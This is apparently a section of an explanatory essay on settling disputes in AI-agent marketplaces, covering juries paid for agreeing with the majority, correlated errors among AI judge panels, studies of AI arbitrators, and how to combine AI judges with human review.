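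4. The side with the most votes wins. Jurors who voted for it share the fees and also receive the deposits of those who did not.
5. A party can appeal, and each appeal doubles the jury and adds one, so a jury of three becomes seven and then 15.

Paying jurors for agreeing with each other discourages them from voting without looking at the evidence. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) points out that jurors paid a flat fee could just toss a coin. Jurors who must match strangers' votes without talking to them need an answer the others are likely to choose too, and the truth is an obvious choice. Game theorists call such an answer a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

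But jurors who are paid to agree with each other do not always agree on the truth. Suppose a juror earns $5 for voting with the majority and loses a $10 deposit otherwise. After an hour with the security report, the juror notices that the reviewer never looked at refunds, and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other jurors will miss this and side with the reviewer. An honest vote for the buyer is worth 0.3 × $5 − 0.7 × $10 = −$5.50 on average, while a vote for the reviewer is worth 0.7 × $5 − 0.3 × $10 = $0.50. The juror does better by voting against the evidence, and would have done better still by not spending the hour. Raising the reward or the deposit widens the gap between the two averages.

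Drawing jurors in proportion to their deposits makes a jury hard for one person to control. Splitting a deposit across many accounts doesn't win extra seats. Someone who holds 30 percent of all deposits has about a 22 percent chance of a majority on a jury of three, 13 percent on a jury of seven and 5 percent on a jury of 15. UMA, which settles disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket, doesn't draw a jury and instead weights each vote by the number of tokens the voter holds. According to *Accord*, one holder with about a quarter of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market in March 2025.

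People use Kleros, but its record is little evidence of its accuracy. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) reports that Kleros had, by its own count, settled more than a thousand disputes. These concerned escrow payments, insurance and, often, whether an entry belonged on a list, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023). A similar service, Aragon Court, had settled fewer than 50. In 2020 nobody had measured how often Kleros's jurors were wrong, so the claim that they converge on the truth was still a conjecture.

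### What a majority adds

If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. All three are right 51.2 percent of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4 percent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If the three are always wrong on the same cases, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, the same as one judge.

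Most panels fall in between. In a simple model, all judges give the same answer in a share ρ of cases, as if only one had voted, and vote independently in the rest. If a is the accuracy of one judge and M the accuracy of an independent majority, the panel is right with probability

**ρa + (1 − ρ)M**

In this model, ρ is also the correlation between any two judges' errors. The middle column uses 0.39, the average correlation among nine AI judges in the next study.

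| Judges, each right 80% of the time | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.39 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 85.9% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 88.7% | 80% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 91.0% | 80% |

A panel with a correlation of 0.39 between judges cannot exceed 92.2 percent accuracy, no matter how many judges it has, because in 39 percent of cases it is as likely to be wrong as a single judge.

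### Models that make the same mistakes

Real panels of AI models have done worse than the figures in the middle column. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7 percent and its best member 84.2 percent.

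Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

**k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)**

The nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. By the same measure, human annotators supplied between four and six. When all nine models agreed on an answer, it was right only 91 percent of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges would almost never have been wrong. The sentences they judged are hard even for people, who often disagree about them, but many disputes are also hard to judge.

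Other kinds of questions give similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong agreed on the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

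Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors overlapped. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. Combining models rarely beat using the best one alone.

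Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models whether claims were true. If two judges accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

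In one test, which read the judgements from the models' internal signals, the correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Suppose each judge accepts 15 percent of bad work. Two judges from the same family would then both accept 6.8 percent of it, and two from different families 5.6 percent. If two judges from the same family each accepted only 10 percent, they would both accept 4.2 percent. In this example, using more accurate judges helps more than using judges from different families. The measurements are consistent with this. Pairs of models from different families shared almost as many mistakes as pairs from the same family, while the rate of shared mistakes across all pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent.

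That study used open models, and the best commercial models probably accept fewer false claims. If the contractor also runs on a similar model, it may miss the same flaw as both judges.

### AI arbitrators and human decisions

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five AI models on 259 disputed Polymarket bets that UMA's token holders had already decided by vote. The models could search the web, but only for information from before the vote. The best three agreed with the voters in 88 to 90 percent of cases, while GPT-4o agreed in 78 percent. Each model answered three times per dispute. Qwen Max gave the same answer every time in 96 percent of cases, so asking it again would seldom have corrected a mistake.

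This measures agreement with the voters, who can also be wrong. One of the most heavily traded disputes, in a market where more than $200 million had changed hands, was about whether the dark jacket that Ukraine's president wore to a NATO summit counted as a suit. The voters decided that it did not, and many traders objected. A model that matches such a vote has predicted what the voters would accept, which is the skill that rewards for voting with the majority encourage.

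A smaller test used 99 customer complaints against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange that sends some of its disputes to Kleros. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports how often each model sided with the customer:

| Model | Decisions for the customer, out of 99 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 |

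All three had the same instructions and files as the human jurors. Opus 4.7's decisions were the closest to the jurors'. Eleven verdicts changed between the older and newer versions of Claude, ten of them in the company's favour. In one of these cases, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been unused for years, and Lemon had no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older version took this as a strong sign of fraud. The newer version found Lemon's defence weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim.

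The two versions differed on who has to prove what, which the rules evidently left open, so neither answer is clearly wrong. A company that knows how a version tends to rule could specify that version in its contracts.

The three writers, who all work for or help to run Kleros, recommend panels of several models, perhaps dozens, to average out such leanings. Averaging removes leanings that point in different directions, but not one that most of the panel shares. In the writers' own figures, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 agreed on only four decisions for the customer, and ChatGPT made only three such decisions, so a majority of the three models would have sided with the customer in seven cases at most.

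*Judge AI* (2026) compared GPT with human judges but, like all these tests, had no objective standard for which of them decided better. It suggests letting AI decide low-stakes disputes that can be settled by applying rules mechanically, with human judges able to review the result. Developers can now at least measure AI's agreement with people on more cases. Paper Notes' *CyberJurors* describes a set of 6,000 e-commerce disputes, each with the votes of 17 human jurors, and a system of AI jurors that look up earlier verdicts before they vote.

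Arbitration firms are keeping people in charge. The American Arbitration Association built its AI arbitrator from more than 1,500 awards in construction cases, and a human arbitrator confirms or revises each decision. The association expects savings that start at 35 to 45 percent, according to Gonzalez, Rosenthal and Zavala in *2026 Int'l Arbitration Trends*. With those savings, a $300 arbitration would still cost $165 to $195, too much for a $100 job. Human review also protects the award. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitrator's award because it relied too heavily on AI.

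Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC, plans a system closer to what a market of agents needs. In an October 2026 interview, its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said the system would run on the company's Arc blockchain, review disputed work by AI agents and decide whether to release the payment. AI jurors or arbitrators would work alongside human arbitrators, with deposits at stake. According to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*, Allaire did not present the system as already running, so there are no results yet.

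### What to leave to a panel

An AI panel can settle a dispute when the contract and the record contain the answer. It could decide whether a security report covers every file named in the contract, whether a late delivery was the buyer's fault, or whether a translation omits a chapter. The marketplace should first write down who has to prove what, since otherwise the answer will depend on which model it chooses. As with any AI grader, the marketplace should test each judge on cases with known outcomes and repeat the test before switching to a new version.

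Two accurate AI judges from different developers are probably enough if the marketplace has a person review the work when they disagree. For example, each judge might catch 85 percent of bad work and wrongly refuse 10 percent of good work, with a correlation of 0.26 between their errors.

| | Both accept | They disagree | Both refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad work | 5.6% | 18.9% | 75.6% |
| Good work | 83.3% | 13.3% | 3.3% |

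If the person decides the split cases correctly, d rises from 0.85 to 0.94 and f falls from 0.10 to 0.03. When half of the disputes concern bad work, about 16 percent go to a person. At $30 per review, that costs an average of less than $5 per dispute. Sending Taobao's close cases to experienced jurors follows the same principle. The marketplace should also have people recheck a random sample of unanimous verdicts, since the models can all make the same mistake.

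Paying AI jurors for voting with the majority would be a mistake. Like paying only the contractors whose answers match, it rewards running the most common model. It would be better to pay each juror a flat fee and hold a deposit that the juror loses only for wrong answers on planted disputes, which the marketplace has already settled. The obvious answer must be wrong in some of these disputes, or a juror could pass without reading the evidence.

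A person should decide when the contract is ambiguous, when the parties need an award that a court will enforce, or when the price is large enough to pay for an expert. People's errors overlap less than models' errors do, so a second human opinion adds more than a tenth model. But the person must know the subject. If the reviewer opened every payment file and the buyer claims that the review was still careless, a security expert needs to read the payment code, because neither a jury of shop owners nor a panel of models that miss the same flaws can settle the dispute. On a $100 job, nobody will pay for that expert unless many buyers bring the same complaint together.
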